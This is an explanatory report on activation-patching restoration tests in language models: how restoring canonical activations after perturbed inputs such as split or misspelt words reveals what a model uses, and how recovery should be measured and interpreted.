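# Causal tests of whether restoring internal representations changes a language model's outputs

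## Standard inputs, perturbed inputs and the model's internal states

Language models take in text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the model starts. It normally turns the word "table" into a single token, but if the vocabulary also contains "ta" and "ble", a researcher can feed the model those two tokens instead. Models often handle split words well, and *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) uses "table" to introduce the question of how they do it. A model may rebuild the word, so that from some point onwards its internal state resembles the one it would have reached from the single token. Or it may never form the word and get its answer from the pieces.

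In a restoration test, a researcher runs the model on an unusual input, forces part of its internal computation to match what it computes for the usual input, and checks whether the usual answer comes back. The same approach works for misspelt words, missing words or reworded questions.

### From tokens to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer begins by looking up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, or long list of numbers. In Llama 2-7B, the Meta model that Busigin and Pinter mainly study, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. "Table", "ta" and "ble" each have their own embedding. The lookup doesn't combine "ta" and "ble" into "table", so any recombining has to happen in later computation.

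That computation runs through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 2-7B. Each layer has two main parts. Attention carries information between positions in the text, always from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", a small neural network) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to a running vector at that position, the residual stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the update as

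h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the residual stream at position i after layer l, a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP block adds. An activation is any vector that the model computes at a given layer and position, so h, a and m are all activations. Researchers can record them, and they can also overwrite them while the model is running.

Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so "ta" receives no information from "ble". A rebuilt "table" can therefore appear only at the second piece or later. For the same reason, only the last position of a prompt has access to the whole prompt, as Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) point out in the background to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. The model predicts the next token at that position by converting the final residual stream into logits, one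 score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

Researchers often compare two activations by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Busigin and Pinter use it near the end of the network to compare the activation at the last piece of a split word with the activation for the same word given whole. The similarity is 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or".

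### What counts as the standard form

A canonical input is the standard form of an input, and a perturbed input changes that form but keeps the intended meaning or answer. For tokenization, the distinction is exact. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which learns its vocabulary by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. The tokenizer applies these merges in the same order to new text, so it always splits the same text the same way. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) defines the valid tokenizations of a string x as all token sequences t for which decode(t) = x, and the canonical tokenization as the one the tokenizer produces. The number of valid tokenizations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

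Other perturbations alter the text itself. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, delete words, replace them with function words, shuffle the letters inside words, or interleave irrelevant sentences. They leave the answer choices and the part of a passage that contains the answer unchanged, so the correct answer stays the same. Deletion and replacement do the most damage, shuffled spelling does less, and irrelevant sentences do the least. The heaviest setting corrupts 100% of the text eligible for perturbation. The answer key is still valid at that setting, but a person reading the prompt might not be able to work out the question.

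What counts as "canonical" also depends on the tokenizer. Alibaba's Qwen3 tokenizer already splits Gujarati text almost into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi estimate that a typical Gujarati sentence has roughly a dozen valid tokenizations under Qwen3 and about 10^60 under Google's Gemma 3. Feeding in single characters therefore barely changes Qwen3's input but drastically changes Gemma's. On a set of science questions in Gujarati, it lowered Qwen3's score from 54.3% to 52.8% and Gemma's from 60.8% to 50.3%.

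The canonical form is also not always the best one for the model. The Llama 3.1 tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000", "0". In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, and accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Unlike tokenization, paraphrasing has no algorithm that defines a standard form, so the researcher arbitrarily picks one wording of a question as the standard and treats the others as departures from it.

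### How well models cope

Splitting text into unusual tokens mostly doesn't ruin a model's performance, even though models train almost entirely on canonical tokenizations. Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models (models with further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation) on 20 benchmarks, using random splits finer than the canonical one and splits into single characters. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct did best, keeping on average 93.4% of its canonical performance under random splits and 90.8% under character-level ones, the figures given in the paper's abstract. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, from the Allen Institute for AI, kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

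Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the test in 27 languages with newer models and other benchmarks, and drew their random splits from all the valid ones. The table shows the average share of canonical performance that each model lost in the two studies.

| Inputs | Model | Loss, random splits | Loss, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 20 benchmarks | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| English, 20 benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.3% | 20.6% |
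| English, 20 benchmarks | OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| 27 languages, 6 benchmarks | Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| 27 languages, 6 benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| 27 languages, 6 benchmarks | Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was tested in both studies, and its losses are roughly twice as large outside the English-only setting. The benchmarks and the sampling also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to language alone. Within their own data, Ghosh and Jyothi find that further splitting causes larger losses in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into more pieces. Longer inputs do not explain the losses. When Ghosh and Jyothi kept only splits of nearly the canonical length, accuracy on science questions fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian but only from 88.0% to 87.9% in English.

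The averages combine very different results across tasks. Under character-level splits, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct lost 2.6 points on the ARC-Challenge science questions and 26.6 on Winograd, a test of what a pronoun refers to. The effect can also depend on where a word is split. Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" in two ways. After "ad" plus "vanced", Llama 2-7B's next-token predictions, which included "technology", were close to those for the intact word. After "advance" plus "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

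### Why outputs and probes leave the question open

A correct answer to a prompt containing a split word does not show whether the model rebuilt the word or answered without doing so. Garg and Beck likewise point out that matching outputs from intact and damaged prompts do not show whether the model preserved the computation behind them.

Zheng and colleagues show that a model's outputs can make an odd split of its input seem more or less disruptive than it is. A base model, which has had no instruction tuning, produces garbled text when its prompt is split into single characters, while an instruction-tuned model answers fluently. But the base model can still identify the words. When asked to repeat an oddly split word, the base version of Llama 3.1 succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. The split also still affects the tuned model. When shown a real misspelling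 beside a correctly spelt word with an odd split and asked which was misspelt, both versions scored near chance (48.2% for the base model and 55.8% for the tuned one).

The most common tool for examining a model's internal states is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the model's activations. Probes and similar decoding methods have produced suggestive results on split words. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that the activation at a word's last piece comes to resemble the vector for the whole word, a process it calls detokenization. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) could likewise decode many canonical tokens from the activations that single characters produced. They add that this alone does not show that the recovered words are important, since they might be a by-product.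 Their results support this caution. On the ARC-Easy science questions, they recovered up to 69.9% of the canonical tokens in Llama-3.2-3B and 53.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, yet Llama's accuracy fell by 35.8 points and Qwen's by only 2.3.

A probe can succeed for reasons unrelated to how the model works. It may detect a correlated property instead of the intended one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. It's also possible that the intended property is present but later layers don't use it.

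Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether models use the information that a probe can decode from them. They trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the model must close each bracket with the right partner. A probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream fairly well (a correlation of about 0.67 with the true depth on harder versions of the task). Removing the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce accuracy on those versions. Blocking one attention link, from a closing bracket to its opening partner, reduced accuracy by about 97 percentage points. The model may still use depth, because further interventions suggested that attention draws on some of the same directions. But the gap between the two interventions' effects could not be predicted from the probe's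 results.

The gap also appears in a full-sized model. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B and split the model's activations into thousands of features. They removed small groups of features and counted how often the model's true-or-false answer flipped. Removing features that the probe weighted heavily and that the output was also sensitive to flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing equally large groups that the probe weighted heavily but to which the output was not sensitive flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

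Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping middle-layer activations in image models that count objects changed the predicted count, although probes could read little about the count from those activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to confirm them.

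### Where restoration tests came from

Researchers began swapping activations inside language models in this way around 2020. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed a method from causal inference that can separate a drug's direct effect from the effect of the aspirin patients take for its side effects. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 rated "he" about 0.14 times as likely as "she"; with "man" in place of "nurse" the ratio was about 13. They measured how much of that change ran through a given neuron by keeping "nurse" in the prompt and setting the neuron to its value for "man". The same year Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, introduced the interchange intervention, which replaces an activation from one input with that from another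 and checks whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. They looked for where BERT, an early transformer, stored and used the relation between two words such as "plants" and "flowers". Probes could read the relation at 34 of 36 candidate locations, so probing did little to narrow the search. Interchanges at one of them changed the model's answers as predicted, but only within subsets of the data, the largest with 98 of 2,678 examples. Meng and colleagues then used swaps to restore answers that a model had lost, a method they called causal tracing. They added random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" in a prompt that GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle", and put back one clean activation at a time. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single well-placed activation brought back 8.7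 of them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) treats causal tracing as one variant of activation patching, now the usual name for the whole family, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several other names for much the same operation. The experiments on split and misspelt words also restore clean activations, but they start from an input that a person could type or a tokenizer could produce instead of from added noise.

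## What a restoration test does and what its result implies

### The three runs

A restoration test runs the same model three times. Suppose the canonical prompt x is "The table is made of", which has five tokens, and the perturbed prompt x′ splits "table" into "ta" and "ble", which makes six. The residual streams at position i after layer l are h(i, l) for x and h′(i, l) for x′, where layer 0 refers to the embeddings.

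In the canonical run, the model processes x while the researcher saves the activations and the output, perhaps a high probability for "wood". In the perturbed run, the model processes x′, and the researcher records how far the output has moved. The patched run also starts from x′. The model computes its activations in the usual order until it reaches the chosen site. There the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved canonical one, and the model carries on from the altered state. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) writes a patched run as M(P | Φ), for a model M, a prompt P and a set of replacements Φ. In that notation, a restoration at one site is

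M(x′ | h′(i, l) ← h(j, l))

where j is the position in the canonical run that supplies the activation and i is the position in the perturbed run that receives it.

The two positions can differ because splitting a word into more tokens shifts every token after it. "Table" is the second token of x, and "ble" is the third token of x′. A researcher who suspects that the model rebuilds the word at "ble" would therefore copy h(2, l) into position 3. "Ta" stays in the prompt, and later tokens can still attend to it. Copying at layer 0 therefore gives exactly what the model would compute for the tokens "The", "ta", "table", "is", "made", "of", not for the canonical prompt. A misspelling that keeps the number of tokens the same avoids this problem.

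The test also requires the canonical and perturbed outputs to differ. If the model gives "wood" the same probability after the split, there is nothing to restore, and a patched run that produces "wood" doesn't show that the patch had any effect.

The site can be the residual stream or the output of one part of a layer. The residual stream is a running sum, so overwriting it discards everything that the perturbed run has built up at that position. Overwriting the attention output a(i, l) changes one term of the sum and leaves the perturbed h′(i, l − 1) in place. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream and then narrowing the search to single components. The last step they suggest is path patching, in which the altered activation reaches only one chosen later component. Path patching can show whether a component affects the output directly or only through another component.

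### Results that hold by construction

Some restorations succeed or fail whatever the model has learned. The most important case is replacing the residual stream at every position after one layer. Call that whole set of vectors H(l). The next layer computes its output from H(l) and from weights that stay fixed, so H(l + 1) = F(H(l)), where F is that layer's function. Chaining these functions up to the last layer, L, gives the next-token probabilities as

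p = U(F_L(… F_{l+1}(H(l)) …))

where U turns the final vector at the last position into probabilities. The input does not appear in this formula except through H(l). Once the canonical H(l) is in place, the output has to be the canonical one.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, derive this result for the usual modern transformer design and check it with two unrelated questions. They gave SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, the question "What language is spoken in France?" and overwrote its residual stream with the one from "What is the capital of Australia?". The model answered "Canberra" whichever of its 30 layers they patched. The KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the patched and donor outputs was exactly zero at every layer, as it was at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B. An untrained network with random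 weights would also give zero, so the result doesn't show that every layer stores the capital of Australia. It is mainly useful for checking the code, since a nonzero divergence means that the patch went to the wrong place.

The guarantee covers only the next token. To write a longer answer, the model appends that token and computes a new position, which attends to all the earlier ones. Each earlier position supplies a key, which helps determine how much attention it receives, and a value, the information it passes on. The model computes separate keys and values at every layer and normally stores them for reuse in the KV cache.

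If a researcher restores the whole state after layer 12, the keys and values from layer 13 upwards are canonical, but those in layers 1 to 12 still come from the perturbed prompt. Each newly generated token passes through those twelve layers first and can pick up perturbed information there, so the answer may start with the right word and then drift. For a swap at a single layer, the derivation by Qasim and colleagues guarantees only the next token, although they conclude more broadly that future outputs depend on the input history only through the current residual vectors.

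To guarantee a longer match, a researcher would have to restore the keys and values at every layer. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) transfers the cache this way, but between a model's versions before and after fine-tuning rather than between two inputs. Some of its conditions transfer the cache for the prompt only, and another also transfers it for every generated token. With one model and two inputs, a fully canonical prompt cache and the canonical first token would determine the rest of the answer if the model always picks the most probable token.

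Other experiments patch only some of the activations and score the finished answer. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of how models follow instructions, applies its patches only while the model reads the prompt. Otherwise the code would copy the saved prompt activations onto every generated token. The study then checks whether the new answer satisfies the instruction on which the two original answers differed, which the architecture does not guarantee.

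The order of computation determines several other results in advance. The table assumes that the canonical and perturbed inputs have the same number of tokens.

| What the researcher restores | Effect on the next token | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any position before the first changed token, at any layer | None | These positions receive nothing from later tokens, so the two runs already agree there |
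| An unchanged token, at the embedding layer | None | The lookup gives the same vector in both runs |
| All the changed tokens, at the embedding layer | Full recovery | The input is now the canonical one |
| The last position, after the last layer | Full recovery | The model computes its logits from this vector alone |
| Any other position, after the last layer | None | No attention remains to carry the information across |

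Researchers often restore one position at a time at every layer and plot the results as a grid. If the prompt contains a single changed word, the effect must begin at that word in the embeddings and finish at the last position, so strong effects at these two corners are expected. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) transferred states from many kinds of token, and all of them moved the model away from its original answer. The paper attributes this to inserting the states at the final position of the prompt. Its measure is also weaker than a restoration test's. In one example, the original answer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.05, which shows that the patch displaced that answer but not that the correct answer replaced it.

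The informative results are those between the corners of the grid. Suppose that restoring the state at a misspelt word's position brings back the answer up to layer 10 and then gradually stops working, while restoring the state at the last position starts to work at layer 18. Those depths depend on what the model learned in training. They suggest that later positions have received the necessary information from the word by about layer 10, and that the last position has it by layer 18. Success at layer 1 or 2 is much less informative, because restoring the word's state so early is almost the same as correcting its spelling.

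In their experiment on facts, Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single activation had a strong effect at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. In "The Space Needle", that token is "le", because the model splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le". They treated the effect at the subject's last token as their finding and described the strong effects in late layers at the end of the prompt as unsurprising. When restoring the state at a word's position stops working in later layers, that state may still contain the word, but the rest of the model no longer depends on that position for it.

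### Restoring compared with disrupting

A disruption test is the reverse of a restoration test. The model processes the canonical input, and the researcher inserts an activation from the perturbed run to see whether the answer changes. The two tests can give opposite results about whether a site matters.

Suppose a model has two components, A and B, each equal to 1 on the canonical input and 0 on the perturbed one, and its output is 1 when it gives the canonical answer. If the output is max(A, B), either component being 1 is enough to produce that answer, but if it is min(A, B), both must be 1.

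| Output | Restore A alone (A = 1, B = 0) | Disrupt A alone (A = 0, B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| max(A, B) | 1: everything recovered | 1: nothing lost |
| min(A, B) | 0: nothing recovered | 0: everything lost |
| (A + B) / 2 | 0.5: half recovered | 0.5: half lost |

A researcher who ran only the disruption test would conclude that A does nothing in the max case, and one who ran only the restoration test would conclude the same in the min case. Heimersheim and Nanda, who use the equivalent logical gates OR and AND, describe a successful restoration as showing that an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. A successful disruption shows that the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and neither result implies the other.

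"Sufficient" and "necessary" both need the qualification "in this context". In the restoration test, A is sufficient while everything else keeps its perturbed value. In the disruption test, A is necessary while everything else keeps its canonical value. A different perturbation could change either conclusion. The perturbed input in a restoration test also still supplies much of the information the model uses. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts can find components that process the person, but not those that determine that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both runs. Similarly, restoring "table" does not test the components that process "is made of".

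Restoring A alone and disrupting B alone both produce the state A = 1, B = 0. The same equivalence holds for the residual stream after any one layer of a real model, if the inputs have equal length. Restoring a set of positions S gives canonical vectors in S and perturbed vectors elsewhere, and so does disrupting every position outside S. If restoring S brings back the whole answer, disrupting all the other positions at that layer loses nothing. The effect of disrupting S itself can't be inferred from the restoration and has to be tested separately.

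Restoring and disrupting components one at a time can both miss a component that matters. Suppose the output is max(min(A, B), min(C, D)), so the model has two routes to the answer and each route needs two components. Restoring A alone changes nothing because B is still 0, and disrupting A alone changes nothing because C and D still supply the answer. Restoring A and B together would show that A matters. But testing every combination of n components takes 2^n runs, so researchers can do it only for small groups.

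In a deep network, a restored activation also carries the results of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in an early layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Disrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion. When the prompt is replaced with random words, however, the neuron is the only one of these that brings the completion back when restored by itself. Its saved value already reflects the original "Nobel" and "Peace" and a working head, although all of these are still perturbed in the patched run. A researcher who looked only at restorations could mistake the neuron for the place where the model recognises the phrase, when it is the last step of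 a longer process. Similarly, if restoring a rebuilt word's state at layer 15 brings back the answer, the model may have assembled the word in any earlier layer.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these arrangements in GPT-2 small. In one task, the model had to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They searched for the important connections between components once by disruption and once by restoration. They classified connections they found only by disruption as AND, those they found only by restoration as OR, and those they found both ways as additive, like the average in the table above.

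Chen and colleagues then removed one or two connections leading into the same component and measured the change in the output. For AND connections, removing one had about as much effect as removing two. Removing one OR connection had little effect, and for additive connections, removing a second clearly increased the effect. These results support the classification, but the check is not fully independent, because the connections had been sorted partly by a disruption much like removal. When they compared the connections with an earlier analysis of the task, the OR connections into a component nearly always came from parts with the same function, and the AND connections typically came from parts with different functions.

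Both AND and OR patterns occur in a real model, and the OR cases are a form of the backup behaviour that complicates many such experiments. It is unclear how common each pattern is. One search method found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and additive connections, while another found far more additive ones. The labels also depend on the disruption and restoration searches keeping similar numbers of connections. If the disruption search keeps many more, some additive connections will be mislabelled as AND.

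### When a state counts as a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a representation. In that sense, every restoration test restores a representation, and a successful test gives no information about what the activation represents. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more narrowly, for a state that stands for something and helps to explain what a system does. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three testable conditions for this narrower sense. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

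The information condition concerns a pattern across many inputs. A single vector is a constant, and a constant can't reduce anyone's uncertainty about anything. Harding measures the information by

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's average error, as measured by cross-entropy, can't be lower than that remaining uncertainty. A probe that does well on inputs outside its training set therefore shows that the activations carry at least a certain amount of information.

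To test whether a model uses a property Z, Harding proposes an intervention that reduces the information about Z in an activation while leaving information about other properties intact. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the activation, so the reduction should hold for every plausible kind of probe. If the model uses Z, its output should then get worse in the expected way. For example, suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should move both probabilities towards 50%. A shift from "is" to "was" would not be evidence that the model had been using grammatical number.

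The misrepresentation condition is meant to explain errors. In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If the explanation is right, BERT should become more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

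A restoration test bears most directly on whether the model uses a representation, since it changes an internal state and observes the effect on the output. Its weakness is that it replaces the whole activation at the site. The vector for "table" may carry the word's identity, its part of speech and its position in the prompt, and in later layers perhaps also a prediction that "wood" comes next. Any of these could bring back the answer. Harding requires that other properties stay unchanged, which would rule out most restorations of a full vector as evidence about one particular property. Researchers can partly address this by training probes for the other properties and checking how much the restoration alters them, or by restoring only part of the vector.

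One successful restoration provides very little evidence that the information condition is met, but a large set of them provides more. If restoring the saved state for each of several hundred words brings back that word's answer, the states must differ in ways related to the words. They might still encode the answers rather than the words themselves, which is most likely near the end of the network.

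A restoration also looks much like Harding's test for misrepresentation, because it replaces a faulty state and the output improves. Harding warns against treating swaps between inputs as such a test. The researcher must assume that the donor state represents the property correctly and represents everything else as the original state did. Without those assumptions, the swap shows what would happen if the component were in the state it had on another input, which may differ from what would happen if it represented this input correctly.

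Split and misspelt words are a relatively favourable case because the intended word is the same in both inputs. But an answer can also disappear because the perturbed state carries no information about the word, which Harding counts as a missing representation, not a mistaken one. To demonstrate a mistake, a test would have to show that the model treated the word as a different word. The earlier example, in which Llama 2-7B predicted "raft" and "iet" after "advance" plus "d", may be such a case. A restoration that removed those two predictions and brought back "technology" would be better evidence of misrepresentation than one that only raised the right answer's score.

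Other accounts of representation put less weight on error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes criteria for beliefs that include accuracy and use, and finds Harding's misrepresentation condition redundant for its purposes. Yetman's *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives four jointly sufficient conditions for a state to represent a feature, none of which is misrepresentation. The conditions are that the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Yetman does not require the behaviour to be successful, since a person who consistently misreads a map of Toronto will reliably get lost but is still using a map.

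By Yetman's standard, a successful restoration is good evidence that later layers can exploit a state when it is present. Testing robustness, meaning that the behaviour survives small changes in conditions, takes many prompts and several kinds of perturbation. Whether the state plays a causal role in the model's normal processing is harder to establish, because the max example shows that a state can be sufficient while the model has another way to reach the same answer. For split words, a successful restoration also does not show that the model can build the restored state from the pieces, because the researcher took that state from a run in which the model received the whole word.

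## Scoring recovery and ruling out trivial explanations

### The recovery fraction

Restoring one activation often brings back only part of the canonical result, so researchers need a scale for partial success. They usually start from the logit difference, which is the logit of the canonical answer minus the logit of a competing answer. Suppose that the difference between "wood" and "metal" is 4 in the canonical run, −2 in the perturbed run and 1 in the patched run. The recovery fraction R is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

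R = (patched − perturbed) / (canonical − perturbed) = (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 50%

R alone doesn't show whether the answer changed. In this example, "wood" overtakes "metal" when the difference passes 0, which happens at 33% recovery. If the canonical difference were 1 and the perturbed one −5, "wood" would need 83% recovery to overtake "metal", so a patch with 50% recovery would leave "metal" ahead. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models pick the largest of several numbers, therefore also counts how often the expected token ranks first in the whole vocabulary. At some sites, the logit difference moved but the answer almost never changed.

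A patch can also score well by damaging the model. If it wiped out all the information in the logits, the difference between "wood" and "metal" would be 0, and the formula would give 33% recovery. A LessWrong post, *how to think about activation patching*, notes that when the difference runs from −x to x, setting every logit to zero gives 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately. A real recovery should make "wood" more probable, while a patch that only does damage mostly makes "metal" less probable.

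The formula can give misleading percentages when the canonical and perturbed results are close together. If the canonical difference is 0.2, the perturbed one 0.1 and the patched one 0.4, recovery is 300%, even though patching changed the result by only 0.3. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, met this problem with models that judge whether two passages have the same author. For their main results, they dropped the percentage and counted how often the patched model still ranked the same-author passage first. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies models that read bar charts, keeps the percentage and confirms that no gap is below 0.000001. That check prevents division by zero but would still allow a gap as small as the 0.1 in the example above.

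Another remedy is to average before dividing. If one prompt has a gap of 6 and a gain of 3, and another has a gap of 0.1 and a gain of 0.3, the mean of the two recovery fractions is 175%, but the total gain divided by the total gap is 54%. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses this kind of ratio of means. However, prompts with large gaps dominate the result.

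Recovery values outside 0–100% can also be genuine. Suppose the canonical run differs from the perturbed run in two attention heads, one adding 8 to the logit difference and the other subtracting 2, so that the logit difference rises from −2 to 4. Restoring only the first head gives 6, or 133% recovery, and restoring only the second gives −4, or −33%. But negative values can have another cause, so the sign of R alone doesn't show that a component works against the canonical output. In the language-switching study by Kulumba and colleagues, a planted Latin phrase makes a model change from English to French. Restoring single MLP outputs in layers 5 to 30 gave recoveries of −5% to −20%, which the study attributes to a mismatch between the restored output and the corrupted states around it, not to MLP blocks that suppress French.

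Some researchers clip R to the range from 0 to 1, which hides values below 0 and above 1. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that clipping also creates ceiling effects, because a patch that overshoots gets the same score as one that restores the canonical result exactly.

### What averages and best results hide

An average recovery of 50% could mean that every prompt recovered half its gap, or that half the prompts recovered completely and the others not at all. Averaging over the two directions of a swap also loses information. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) swaps activations between two runs in both directions and reports the mean of the two recovery rates. Swapping A alone would give a mean of 50% for each of the earlier circuits, max(A, B), min(A, B) and (A + B)/2,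 which hides the difference between them.

Reporting the best of many patches can make a typical patch seem more effective than it is. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, at least one patch led Llama 3.1 8B to the right answer on 99.5% of maths questions. But the researchers tried states from every token of a written solution at about half the model's layers, and the average success rate at a single layer was between 18.2% and 32.7%. To find out whether a promising site is reliable, researchers can choose it on one set of prompts and test it on another.

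### Choosing what to measure

The same patch can look weak or complete depending on the measure. Suppose for simplicity that "wood" and "metal" are the only possible next tokens, and that the canonical and perturbed logit differences are still 4 and −2. The table gives the recovery for three patches. In the KL divergence row, recovery is the fraction by which the patch reduces the perturbed run's divergence from the canonical output.

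| Measure | Patched difference −1 | Patched difference 1 | Patched difference 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| Probability of "wood" | 17% | 71% | 97% |
| KL divergence | 40% | 88% | 99% |
| Exact answer | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The logit difference is linear in the logits, which suits a transformer because each component's addition to the residual stream tends to shift the logits by a certain amount. The effect of that shift on a probability depends on the starting point. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The logit difference also cancels out anything that raises both answers' logits equally, such as a component that makes material names in general more likely.

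Exact-answer accuracy is closest to what most people care about, but it misses any change that doesn't alter the answer. If ten components each contribute a tenth of the recovery, restoring them one at a time may change no answers. Accuracy can also attribute the whole recovery to whichever component happens to change the answer. KL divergence compares the whole output distribution, so it detects a patch that restores "wood" but disturbs many other tokens, and it penalises overshooting. However, it also picks up variation unrelated to the question. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, although they consider accuracy suitable for confirming a finished hypothesis.

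Answers longer than one token need more care. In the number-comparison study, the next-token measures cover only the first digit, so they can count a mixed answer with the right first digit and wrong later ones. The chart-reading study scores a complete answer a = (a₁, …, a_T) instead:

S(a) = log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log P(a_T | a₁, …, a_{T−1})

It then replaces the logit difference with S(correct answer) − S(competing answer). This covers every token, but it still compares only two answers supplied by the researcher, and the model might write a third when generating freely.

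### An earlier comparison of metrics and corruptions

In 2023, Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda published the first systematic comparison of these choices, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. They found that both the metric and the way of corrupting a prompt changed which components appeared important. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

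Zhang and Nanda's main objection to probability is that it can miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such attention heads in the "John and Mary" task, which Chen and colleagues also used. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which left the original answer with an average probability of 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower the probability by at most 0.03. One head lowered it by 0.022, just short of the detection threshold of two standard deviations from the mean effect. The logit difference detected both heads. When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005, and only the logit difference detected the two heads.

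To compare corruptions, they used 145 pairs of factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They either swapped one landmark for the other or added random noise to the landmark's embeddings, as Meng and colleagues had done. They then restored MLP outputs at the landmark's last token in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. With noise, recovery peaked clearly around layer 16. With token replacement, that peak was no longer prominent. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement.

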